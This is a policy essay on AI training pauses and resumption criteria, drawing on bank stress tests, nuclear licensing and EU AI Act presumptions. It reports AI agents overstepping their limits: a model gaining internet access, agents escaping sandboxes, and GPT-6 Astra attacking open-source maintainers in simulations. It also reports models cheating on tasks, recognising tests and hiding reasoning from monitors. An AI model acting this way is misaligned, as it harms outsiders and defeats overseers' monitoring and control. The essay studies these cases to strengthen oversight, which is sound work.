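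Reviewing the workloads individually was a sensible way to limit false holds, because a small evaluation in a sealed environment does not carry the risks of the largest run. Holding the largest run beyond the two-week pause also made sense, because it is difficult to extrapolate from small runs to big ones.

Outsiders have little to check the restart against, however. OpenAI wrote the stricter security requirements during the pause and then judged that it had met them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the time. A developer that sets its own conditions during a pause can fit them to what it has already achieved, though it is natural to write new rules after an incident reveals what the old ones lacked. OpenAI named no individuals as responsible for the decision to restart, and its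 August and September posts contain no dissenting views.

The posts contain no numerical condition for restarting either. OpenAI referred to "strengthened alignment training and thresholds" and to higher bars for the security of its training environments, but gave no levels. It may have private floors. The figures it published, such as the 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Astra, are test results, and the post doesn't tie them to the decision to restart.

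### The September pause

OpenAI stopped training again on 20 September, after a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, while IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reporting on a later OpenAI post, gives 20 September. The later date fits OpenAI's statement that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

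OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. They found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company repaired. It also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, then restarted reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models. OpenAI published its explanation, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, 22 days after the restart, so nobody outside the company could have challenged its reasoning in the meantime.

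The Tribune quotes the central finding from OpenAI's statement, that testing turned up no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without the company's monitors noticing. This standard of proof, stated in words, excludes routes that are both easy and hidden but leaves open those that are difficult or visible. OpenAI could reasonably accept those if its monitors work and its staff respond quickly. But a more capable model may find a difficult route easy, so the finding applies best to models about as capable as the agents that did the testing. It also depends on those agents having tried hard and reported everything they found.

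Neither The Tribune nor The Straits Times reports a numerical condition for the October restart. OpenAI could have published one, such as a set number of hours of escape attempts that reveal no new serious weakness. Readers could then at least have told whether testing stopped because the agents were no longer finding weaknesses or because the company wanted to train again.

OpenAI was under pressure to restart. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it has since described the pause as commercially costly and pointed out that it stopped without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI deserves credit for pausing under that pressure, but the pressure is equally a reason to involve someone without a commercial interest in the restart. METR and Redwood Research, which had found flaws in a separate review,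 had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI published its safety-case guidelines on 28 September, while the September pause was still in force. A safety case begins with a claim, such as "continuing this run is acceptably safe in this environment", and breaks it into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. The company in the earlier examples might claim that agents rarely try to escape, that the sandbox stops nearly every attempt, and that monitors detect the rest in time for staff to act. Numerical floors would support each of these claims. Experts would then judge what the floors don't cover, including whether the three claims together are enough and whether one cause could make them all false.

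The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines call for developers to clean training data so that it doesn't reward cheating. Developers should also keep a model's chain of thought hidden from automated graders, because a model whose reasoning affects its score may learn to hide that reasoning. Other recommendations include repeated attempts to break the sandboxes, tamper-proof records of what agents did, and monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

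Developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set "blocking thresholds" for it, which would strengthen all the other recommendations. These thresholds would act as a floor on the validity of the tests. If a model recognises too many tests, the developer stops training instead of relying on the model's good results. But OpenAI has not published a level, and GPT-6 Astra's record suggests that a strict one would stop a lot of training.

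The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining or the use of finished models inside or outside the company. OpenAI has since extended the idea within its research systems. By November it required an approved safety case for every research job in which models act as agents, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Six weeks earlier it had called full safety cases an aspiration. Its staff may have moved very quickly, but more probably many of the approved cases are simpler than those used in aviation and nuclear engineering.

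Even a full safety case can mislead. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all fourteen people aboard died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the fleet about a year earlier. In the official review of the loss, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. A team that has to argue for safety will tend to look for evidence that supports its argument, and in an AI company the same team may also be waiting to restart its own run.

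AI adds a further problem, because the system changes during the training that the safety case covers. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie every safety case to "a given context" and call for rethinking the method's foundations for frontier AI. Reinforcement learning is meant to change what a model does, so a case that was sound when a run began may be false a month later. The developer would have to treat each case as temporary and name the results that would cancel it, such as a jump in test awareness or a new kind of misbehaviour.

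The method is still worth using despite these criticisms, but they justify appointing a second team to find flaws in the developer's case and letting the experts read its objections alongside that case. A panel given only test scores would face the same temptations, and fewer assumptions would be written down for anyone to challenge.

### Who decides, and what ends a hold

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the company's broader review process. Its models move from research to use by employees to release to outsiders, and each move requires a safety review. The reviewers consider whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and the access it will have. During research they rely mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, because the company is less certain that the model is aligned.

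OpenAI said in November that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. The advisory group consists of staff from several parts of the company, who evaluate risk levels and safeguards and make recommendations to its leadership, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of directors. It reviewed the safety assessment of OpenAI's 2024 model o1 and can delay a release, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*.

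The word "may" lets the company choose which decisions go to either body. A restarted training run is still in the research stage, so a rule about moving between stages doesn't obviously require a review. The safety-case guidelines fill this gap for reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has not publicly named who must approve a case for restarting a major run. The simplest improvement would be a rule that any restart after a safety pause goes to the advisory group for a written recommendation and to the board committee for a vote.

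Company safety frameworks are more explicit about starting a hold than ending one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the frameworks set conditions for halting development when a developer's safeguards are insufficient. Presumably a hold ends when the safeguards become sufficient, but the companies define sufficiency in words rather than numbers. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and for Critical models this requirement also applies during development. Anthropic's 2025 policy asked for an affirmative case that the company had reduced risks from misaligned models to "acceptable levels", as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Google DeepMind's plan sent the company's response to internal councils for approval.

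Newer documents have not closed the gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, mainly covers models already deployed outside the company, so it largely doesn't apply to a pause in training. A company can therefore announce a pause under a published rule and end it under a standard that only its own staff can interpret. Experts need some of the flexibility that a word like "acceptable" gives them to consider new evidence, but they could still be required to explain, in each case, what they counted as acceptable and why.

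### Refused with good numbers: the bank stress tests

The US Federal Reserve ran a hybrid test for most of a decade. After the 2008 financial crisis, it began an annual review of large banks called the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review. It projected each bank's losses over nine quarters in a hypothetical severe recession and calculated how far the bank's capital, the money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, would fall. The bank had to keep its capital above fixed minimum ratios, including one of 5% in the early years.

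A bank that met every ratio could still fail the Federal Reserve's review, because supervisors also examined how it planned its capital, including how it identified its risks, checked its data and models, and supervised the work. If they found serious weaknesses, the Federal Reserve could object to the bank's plan on these qualitative grounds alone. The bank stayed open and kept lending, but it could not make its planned increases in dividends and share buybacks.

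The Federal Reserve's published results for 2013 to 2018 show ten such refusals:

| Year | Banks reviewed | Refused on qualitative grounds alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 18 | BB&T |
| 2014 | 30 | Citigroup, HSBC North America, RBS Citizens, Santander's US holding company |
| 2015 | 31 | Deutsche Bank's US trust company, Santander's US holding company |
| 2016 | 33 | Deutsche Bank's US trust company, Santander's US holding company |
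| 2017 | 34 | None |
| 2018 | 35 | Deutsche Bank's main US holding company |

Ten of the 181 reviews ended in refusal, about one in 18, though many of the smaller banks were exempt from the qualitative part in the last two years. The refusals involved only six banking groups. BB&T submitted a new plan and passed within months. Citigroup passed the following year, but Santander did not pass until 2017.

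The reasons concerned how well the banks assessed and managed their own risks. In 2014 the Federal Reserve criticised Citigroup's ability to project revenue and losses in important parts of its global business, and the scenarios it used in its own stress tests. It said supervisors had raised some of these problems before and seen too little improvement. It also cited weak governance and controls at HSBC and RBS Citizens, and widespread deficiencies at Santander. In 2015 Deutsche Bank's trust company had some of the highest projected capital ratios of any bank, but the Federal Reserve still rejected its capital plan because of how it identified risks and forecast losses.

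Critics complained that outsiders could not tell how the Federal Reserve had reached these verdicts. There was no published threshold for "weak governance", as there is for a capital ratio, and the Federal Reserve publicly explained each refusal in a paragraph or so. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Federal Reserve disclose more about its qualitative assessment methods and its reasons for objecting. Four of the six groups were foreign-owned, and they received eight of the ten refusals. A fuller record would have let outsiders find out whether their American subsidiaries had weaker planning, having relied on parent companies abroad, or whether supervisors judged them more harshly.

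Defenders of the refusals have a good argument that a bank unable to track its own risks could still show a healthy ratio, because the Federal Reserve projected losses partly from data that the banks supplied. The qualitative review checked whether the ratio was reliable. Later events at Santander support this argument. In September 2014 the Federal Reserve took action against Santander's US holding company after a subsidiary paid a dividend without approval, and in 2016 Santander's American car-lending business had to correct several years of accounts.

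One bank's troubles can't show whether the refusals prevented any failures. None of the six groups collapsed in the years that followed, but that would be true whether the refusals had worked or been unnecessary. The defenders' claim that the review found real weaknesses is better supported than their claim that it made banks safer.

The Federal Reserve withdrew the qualitative objection in steps. It exempted smaller and less complex banks in 2017 and most of the rest in March 2019. It kept the objection for a time for banks that had recently joined the tests. It said the main reason for the change was that the large banks had greatly improved their capital planning. Supervisors would keep examining that planning in their ordinary work, outside the annual pass-or-fail decision.

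The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence against expert determinations in general. The Federal Reserve could have fixed the opacity by publishing longer explanations of its refusals, without giving up the power to refuse. It also had examiners who continued to supervise the banks year-round. AI developers have no comparable supervisor, so if a resumption test dropped its expert determination, only the numerical floors would remain.

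The Federal Reserve sometimes approved a bank's plan on condition that the bank fix named weaknesses within months, as it did with Bank of America in 2015. This middle option would transfer well to paused training runs. A panel could approve a smaller run, list the defects the developer must correct before a larger one, and set a date for checking the corrections.

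## Absolute and relative baselines

The Federal Reserve's 5% minimum was an absolute baseline, so it applied however weak a bank's competitors were. Under a relative baseline, the Federal Reserve might have required each bank to be no weaker than it was a year earlier, or no weaker than its average competitor. In a crisis, when most banks are short of capital, a weak bank can easily match the average.

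### Where a fixed level comes from

People who set an absolute limit for AI training can work backwards from the harm they will tolerate. Suppose a company expects its agents to carry out *N* runs a year, its containment misses a fraction *c* of escape attempts, and a government will accept at most *T* successful escapes a year. The highest acceptable rate of attempts is then

*r* = *T* / (*N* × *c*)

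With 10 million runs a year, containment that misses one escape attempt in 1,000, and a tolerance of one escape a year, the maximum rate of attempts per run, *r*, is 0.01%. If the company later runs ten times as many agents, the rate has to fall to 0.001% to keep the expected harm the same.

A rival's bad behaviour cannot loosen this limit. But *T* is a value judgement, and *N* and *c* are guesses about an unfinished system. The limit also assumes that the test tempts agents to break out about as much as real work does. If testers write scenarios that push agents towards breaking out, the measured rate will be much higher than the rate in ordinary use.

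A relative baseline avoids much of this difficulty. Both models take the same test, so a harsh test raises both scores, and nobody has to say how many escapes are tolerable. The usefulness of the comparison depends on the baseline the developer uses.

### Four things to compare a model with

| Compared with | A model passes if | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Its predecessor | It behaves no worse than the developer's last model | A model as dangerous as the last one, however dangerous that was |
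| A rival's model | It behaves no worse than a competitor's | Anything the chosen competitor tolerates |
| What people can already do without it | It adds little to existing tools | A small extra danger with each model, while the existing tools get more dangerous too |
| Human ability | It is no more capable, or no more error-prone, than people | Rare errors repeated on a huge scale |

The developer knows the previous model best, because it has watched that model in use for months. If the previous model did no serious harm in that time, "no worse than before" is a sensible condition. After a safety pause it often isn't sensible, because the previous model's behaviour may be the reason for the pause. If a company stops training because its agents broke into another company's systems, it could meet this condition without fixing the problem.

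Comparing rivals requires a common test, which in practice means an outside tester. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, counts an agent as cheating when it takes an out-of-scope or prohibited action to finish a task. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found cheating attempts in 12.6% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If each company used the other's model as its baseline, OpenAI would have to cut Sol's rate by more than a third, while Anthropic could let Mythos's rate rise by about 60%. Every model AISI tested cheated at least some of the time, so no competitor provided a cheating-free baseline.

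If a competitor is going to release an equally dangerous model regardless, one company's restraint may achieve little. This is a serious argument for taking rivals into account, but it holds only if the restarted model would replace the rival's. If each model has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, running both raises the chance of at least one disaster to almost 2%.

Comparing a model with existing tools makes most sense when the concern is that people might misuse the information it provides. A model that provides only standard textbook information adds very little danger, even if the subject sounds alarming. The comparison works poorly for models that act on their own, because books and search engines can't do things like break out of a sandbox.

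Human ability can serve as a baseline for capability or for conduct. OpenAI's November proposal would limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, and that limit would rise as people got better tools. For conduct, the difficulty is scale. If an employee breaks a security rule once in 10,000 tasks and a model does so once in 20,000, but the model does a thousand times as many tasks, it will break the rule 500 times as often. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas a company's employees vary.

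### Astra and Sol

*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes AISI's tests of the model before its public release. AISI wanted to know whether agents would attack outsiders without being asked, as agents had done in several incidents that summer. The testers switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking, to see what the model would attempt without them.

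*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated hacking contests, each with a named target that they had permission to attack. Other AI models simulated the computers and people the agents dealt with. Internet access seemed to be on by accident, and the agent began with notes on a long series of failed attempts. One tempting option was a *supply-chain attack*, which here meant slipping malicious code into free software that the target used. The volunteers who maintained that software were not part of the contest.

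Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the agent tried to deliver the malicious code in 29.2% of runs with Astra, 6.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol and none with GPT-5.5. The simulated maintainer sometimes blocked these attempts. Other runs ended earlier, often because the agent could not get past the account creation checks, so the rates might have been higher with more time. AISI also tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

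A rule of "no worse than the predecessor" would have blocked GPT-6 Astra, whose rate was more than four times Sol's. But it would pass a new model with a rate of 6%, which is slightly better than Sol's. An absolute limit of 1% would block that model. The relative rule has since become looser, because OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor. If the baseline were always the previous model, a successor to GPT-6 Astra could attack outsiders in 29% of these simulations and pass.

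The relative comparison also depends on who runs it. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and stronger at staying within its authorised scope. It simulated more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks and counted the serious breaches its monitoring flagged. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the totals, which point the opposite way from AISI's:

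| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Absolute limit of 1% | "No worse than Sol" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated hacking contests | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs | Blocks both | Blocks Astra |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | 73 flags (0.13%) | 34 flags (0.06%) | Passes both | Passes Astra |

Both results could be right. AISI built its scenarios to provoke one kind of failure, while OpenAI's tasks resemble ordinary work, in which few agents have a reason to attack anyone. If one real task in 1,000 resembled AISI's contests, Astra's 29.2% rate in them would add only about 0.03 percentage points to its overall rate. A rule that specifies "1%" or "no worse than Sol" without naming the test therefore lets the developer choose the result by choosing the test. Decisions about restarting should give AISI's test more weight on this danger, because a severe failure that appears only under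 pressure barely affects an average over routine tasks.

The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had attacked most often and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. The new rate is still 8%, far above a limit of 1%, but the effect could be used to distort a relative comparison. A developer could test its new model with the clearer instructions, compare the result with an old one obtained without them, and report a large improvement that came entirely from the prompt.

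Astra also noticed flaws in the simulation more often than the older models did, and sometimes gave them as a reason for attacking. Souly and colleagues can't say how much of the increase this explains. They note that Astra also claimed flaws that didn't exist, and that it attacked targets it had earlier called probably real. Using the same test for both models controls for the test's difficulty, but not for differences in how well each model recognises that it is being tested.

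### Drift

Rules that compare each model with the last one usually allow some tolerance, since two test results are never identical. Suppose each model may be 10% worse than its predecessor, and the first misbehaves in 1% of runs. After *n* releases the rate can be

1% × 1.1^*n*

The figure is 2.6% after ten releases and 10.8% after 25. Every decision complied with the rule, and no panel approved a model much worse than the one before.

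Even a rule with no stated tolerance lets models get somewhat worse, because small tests miss small increases in the failure rate. Suppose a rule blocks a model only if testers find it worse than its predecessor at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. With 3,000 runs of each model, a true failure rate of 1% would have to rise to about 1.75% before the test caught the change four times out of five. Catching a rise from 1% to 1.1% as often would take around 130,000 runs of each model. A developer that runs small tests can therefore release models that worsen faster from one to the next than a developer that runs large tests.

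Statisticians who work on drug trials call the same problem *biocreep*. A company can get a new drug approved by showing that it is not much worse than an existing one. If the next company compares its drug with that slightly weaker one, and later companies do the same, the last drug approved may barely work. The standard protection is to compare each new drug with the best established treatment. Comparing each AI model with the best earlier one would stop the drift. If the best earlier rate is 1% and the tolerance is 10% of that rate, the limit never rises above 1.1%, however many models are released.

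### Relative clauses already in force

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security rules, set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), apply only to the few developers of the most advanced models. The code excuses developers from some duties if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip independent outside evaluation if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply, judged partly by benchmark performance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also need not publish summaries of its safety documents for such a model.

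OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes the clause. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, and it won't consider an update necessary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

These clauses reduce paperwork, which is reasonable when a developer makes minor changes to a model that outsiders have already examined. They don't settle whether a model is safe enough to train or release. The developer skips outside evaluation because of a comparison that outside evaluation might have contradicted. On OpenAI's own alignment results, Astra would have counted as safer than Sol, though it probably would not have qualified overall because it was much better at hacking. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests on a simulated company network that the institute's staff had tried to make secure.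 Astra broke in on every run it finished, and Sol never did. But a model with similar abilities to its predecessor and worse conduct under pressure could pass the comparison.

A clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a rival as the baseline. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

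Public acknowledgement is valuable because it lets outsiders see when the standard moved and who moved it. The promise to remain more protective than the rival is weaker than it sounds. If the rival's safeguards miss 40% of dangerous requests, OpenAI's could miss 39% and still be more protective. The main protection is the check on overall risk, but OpenAI carries it out itself, when a rival's release has given it a commercial reason to be satisfied with the result. The clause covers only releases, but applying it to a resumption test would allow the least careful company to end everyone else's pause.

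Developers compare a model with existing resources most often when they assess biological danger. They measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than with other tools. In OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a model reaches the second of three risk tiers if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

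The baseline date makes a large difference. Suppose 5% of novices could complete some dangerous task with 2021 tools, and each new model raises that figure by four percentage points. If a rule allowed an uplift of up to five points over the tools available at the time, every model would pass, and after five models 25% of novices would succeed. Measured against 2021 tools, the second model would exceed the limit, with an uplift of eight points. Fixing the date makes a relative baseline close to an absolute one.

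A baseline fixed at 2021 tools also has drawbacks. Testers need a control group limited to those tools, which will seem more artificial every year. Eventually the rule will flag models that add nothing to what anyone can already download. Restricting one of those models would protect nobody, although the flag would still show that the overall danger had grown.

### Increase and total: the nuclear rule

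The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines the two kinds of baseline in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which it first issued in 1998 and last revised in 2018. The guide covers requests by a power plant's owner to change the terms of its licence, for example to test a safety valve less often. Engineers estimate how often the plant would suffer *core damage*, in which the reactor fuel overheats and begins to fail. They calculate this frequency before and after the change, and the NRC considers both the increase and the total:

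| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, normally without requiring a calculation of the total |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below about 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The NRC would consider a request from a plant with a total of 5 in 100,000 to make a change that adds 4 in 1,000,000. It would normally refuse the same request from a plant with a total of 12 in 100,000, because that plant is already over the ceiling. All the limits are ten times stricter for an accident that releases a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can leave.

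The NRC tracks the cumulative effect of changes and takes it into account. Otherwise, a plant's owner could ask for twenty changes that each added slightly less than 1 in 1,000,000 to the risk and end up with an increase of nearly 1 in 50,000. Rules that compare a new AI model only with the previous one do not account for cumulative increases.

The numerical guideline is one of five principles the NRC applies. The change must also comply with the regulations (unless the owner is asking for an exemption), keep several independent layers of protection, preserve adequate safety margins, and come with a plan for monitoring its effects. The NRC can therefore refuse a change that has a tiny calculated increase in risk, for instance because it would leave the plant relying on a single pump. The NRC also describes its numerical values as approximate and gives a request more scrutiny as it gets closer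 to a limit.

An AI regulator could copy this structure. It might set a ceiling on the rate of unauthorised actions, allow small increases only for models well below it, and keep a running total of those increases since the last full review. But the estimates would be much less reliable. Nuclear engineers base theirs on decades of records of how often pumps, valves and operators fail. AI developers would rely on tests that a model may recognise, and a new model can differ from its predecessor far more than a change in valve testing alters a plant. The regulator would therefore have reason to leave more room below the ceiling than the NRC does.

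### The 14-day decline

In April 2020 the White House published *Guidelines for Opening Up America Again*, which advised states on when to relax their pandemic restrictions. Before starting, a state was supposed to show a downward trend over 14 days in reported symptoms, and in either confirmed cases or the share of tests that came back positive. Its hospitals also had to be able to treat all patients without crisis measures. The other criteria compared a state only with its own recent past.

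A region that went from 60 new cases a day per 100,000 people to 50 could therefore meet the case criterion, while one that went from 1.0 to 1.2 would fail it despite having far less infection. The choice between two measures also helped states that wanted to reopen, since testing more healthy people lowers the share of positive results even if infections stay the same.

California later adopted absolute limits. From late August 2020, it placed any county with more than seven new cases a day per 100,000 people under its strictest rules. Under that system, the region with 50 cases would have stayed closed, and the other could have opened almost everything.

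Many states reopened in May without meeting even the relative criterion. Early that month, The New York Times found that cases or the share of positive tests were rising in more than half of the reopening states. Nationally, new cases averaged about 20,000 a day in early June and more than 65,000 by late July. Texas and Florida closed their bars again on 26 June.

The surge is poor evidence about the 14-day rule, because so many states ignored it and more testing accounted for some of the rise in recorded cases. California also had a severe wave that winter despite its absolute limits. But the relative rule still has a flaw, because a decline during a lockdown reflects the lockdown and is little guide to the trend after it ends. The federal criteria also gave no case level at which a state should close again, whereas California published one for its counties. A resumption test for AI also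 needs a stated level for stopping again, and a maximum rate of misbehaviour can serve as the threshold for both restarting a run and stopping it.

### Using both

A combined rule requires a model to meet the absolute limit and to be no worse than the best earlier model. The limit prevents a model from passing only because it is no worse than a dangerous earlier one. Without the comparison, a developer with a very safe model could replace it with a riskier one that still met the limit, and developers would have less pressure to improve once they had met it.

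The "best earlier model" should be chosen from models that testers have shown to be capable of the harmful act. A model too weak to carry out an attack will have a perfect record, which no capable model could be sure of matching. GPT-5.5's zero in AISI's simulations may reflect better conduct, less ability or the smaller number of scenarios. The comparison also needs a stated margin, because one lapse in 450 runs is very weak evidence that a model behaves worse than one with no lapses.

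Even a careful version of the combined rule will block some sound trade-offs. Suppose the absolute limits are at most 0.1% of runs with an escape attempt, and at least 99% of planted bad behaviour caught by monitors. The best earlier model attempted escape in 0.08% of runs, and monitors caught 99.6% of its planted misbehaviour. The company retrains it so that it attempts escape in only 0.01% of runs, but it now writes out less of its reasoning and monitors catch only 99.2%. Both results are within the limits. If monitors catch real attempts as often as planted ones, undetected attempts fall by three quarters, from 3.2 per million runs (0.08% × 0.4%) to 0.8 per million (0.01% × 0.8%). The combined rule still blocks the new model because its monitoring score got worse.

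In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra had fewer than half as many serious flags as Sol, but Socket notes that flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords, became more frequent. A rule that compared total flags would pass Astra on this test, but one that compared every category would block it.

A single combined score would allow such exchanges, but someone would have to decide how many credential searches are as bad as one bypassed safeguard, and a developer could hide a serious decline behind several minor improvements. The NRC's approach seems better suited. The absolute limits would stay firm, but a model comfortably below them could be slightly worse than its predecessor on one measure if the developer showed what it gained in return. In the retraining example, experts would still need to judge whether the lower monitoring score was a one-time drop or the start of a trend.

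## Presumptions that experts can override with stated reasons

The combined rule would block the retrained model even though it was probably safer than the one before. A regulator who wants to allow for such cases can make the floor soft, so that a company that misses it may still try to convince experts that training should restart.

### How a presumption works

A rebuttable presumption lets a decision-maker infer something hard to prove from something easy to prove. For example, courts in many countries presume that a person missing for seven years is dead, but a relative with a recent letter from that person can prove otherwise.

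With a soft floor, the easily proved fact that triggers the presumption is a test result. If agents try to escape in 0.3% of runs and the maximum is 0.1%, restarting is presumed unsafe. The trigger has to be automatic, because if the panel must first decide whether a miss "really counts", the company can avoid the presumption by persuading the panel that it doesn't.

The company should have to rebut the presumption. But it already bears the burden of proof in the expert determination, so the presumption needs to add something to that burden. Lawyers distinguish the *burden of production*, a duty to put forward some credible evidence, from the *burden of persuasion*, a duty to convince the decision-maker. James Bradley Thayer, a late nineteenth-century American legal scholar, held that a presumption vanishes once the other side produces credible evidence. Edmund Morgan, a later critic, thought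 the other side should also have to persuade the decision-maker. Rule 301 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs most civil cases in federal courts, follows Thayer.

A soft floor built on Thayer's model would be very weak. Once the company submitted a plausible memo from its own safety team, the panel could treat the missed floor as one fact among many. On Morgan's model, the miss keeps counting against the company until the panel is convinced. This rule is for panels that might be tempted to explain the miss away, since a panel that always reasoned well would lower its estimate of safety after a miss anyway.

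If the company's own committee both prepares the rebuttal and rules on it, the presumption depends entirely on the committee's self-discipline. After a failed rebuttal, training should stay paused, and the company should need new evidence before it can try again. Otherwise it could keep presenting the same case until the membership or mood of the panel hearing it changed, much as unlimited retesting lets an unsafe model pass by luck.

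### Override to hold and override to resume

The difference between a hard and a soft floor shows up in only one of the four possible combinations of test result and expert opinion:

| Test results | Experts' view | With a hard floor | With a soft floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the floor | Restart | Resume | Resume |
| Meet the floor | Don't restart | Hold (override to hold) | Hold (override to hold) |
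| Miss the floor | Restart | Hold | Resume (override to resume) |
| Miss the floor | Don't restart | Hold | Hold |

A company must meet a hard floor before it can resume training, but experts can override a soft floor, so the outcome always matches their view. A soft floor therefore matters only if it is harder for experts to approve a restart after a miss than after a pass. If the same simple majority can approve a restart in both cases, with the same paperwork, the test works the same as one that relies on the panel alone.

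An override to hold keeps the numerical floor in place and adds a further requirement, as in the Federal Reserve's ten refusals of banks with adequate ratios. The worst error it can cause is a false hold, whereas an override to resume can cause a false resumption. Anyone who thinks false resumption is the worse error should therefore require more evidence for an override to resume than for an override to hold.

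Experts may need to override a missed floor so that training can resume, because a safe model that has to pass several floors will fairly often miss one by chance, and scoring rules can contain mistakes. If nobody can waive a floor openly, people under pressure may get around it less visibly, such as by reclassifying unfavorable results as invalid. A recorded override at least lets outsiders see that the model missed the floor and who approved the exception.

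### The European Union's 10^25 FLOP presumption

The EU's AI Act contains a presumption of this kind, although it determines a developer's duties rather than whether training may go ahead. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its developer has extra duties, including evaluating the model, reducing its *systemic risks* (broadly, large-scale harms specific to the most advanced models) and reporting serious incidents.

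Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The notification may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it must reject them.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the burden of producing evidence on the provider. The Commission will consider whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Providers should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. They may not argue that their safeguards make the model safe, since in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still has risks that somebody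 must keep managing.

A resumption test could copy several of the procedural rules in the guidelines. The provider's extra duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments, so the provider doesn't benefit from delay. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends a draft decision and lets the provider respond and see the case file. It gives reasons for its decision either way. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially or the decision turns out to have relied on incomplete or misleading information.

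The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Article 52 lets the provider of a designated model ask for reassessment after six months, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons", and the provider must wait another six months if the Commission refuses. The article gives no equivalent right to a provider whose first attempt to rebut the presumption failed.

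The standard for rebuttal changes over time, because capabilities count as high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission doesn't regard that as a fixed level. As other developers build stronger models, the presumption becomes easier to rebut for a model just above the threshold, even though the model is no safer. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, describes the criteria for rebuttal as qualitative and discretionary, and notes that the Commission has broad leeway in interpreting them. A resumption test would be safer if the company had to rebut a presumption of danger by showing that the danger is low, whatever other companies have built.

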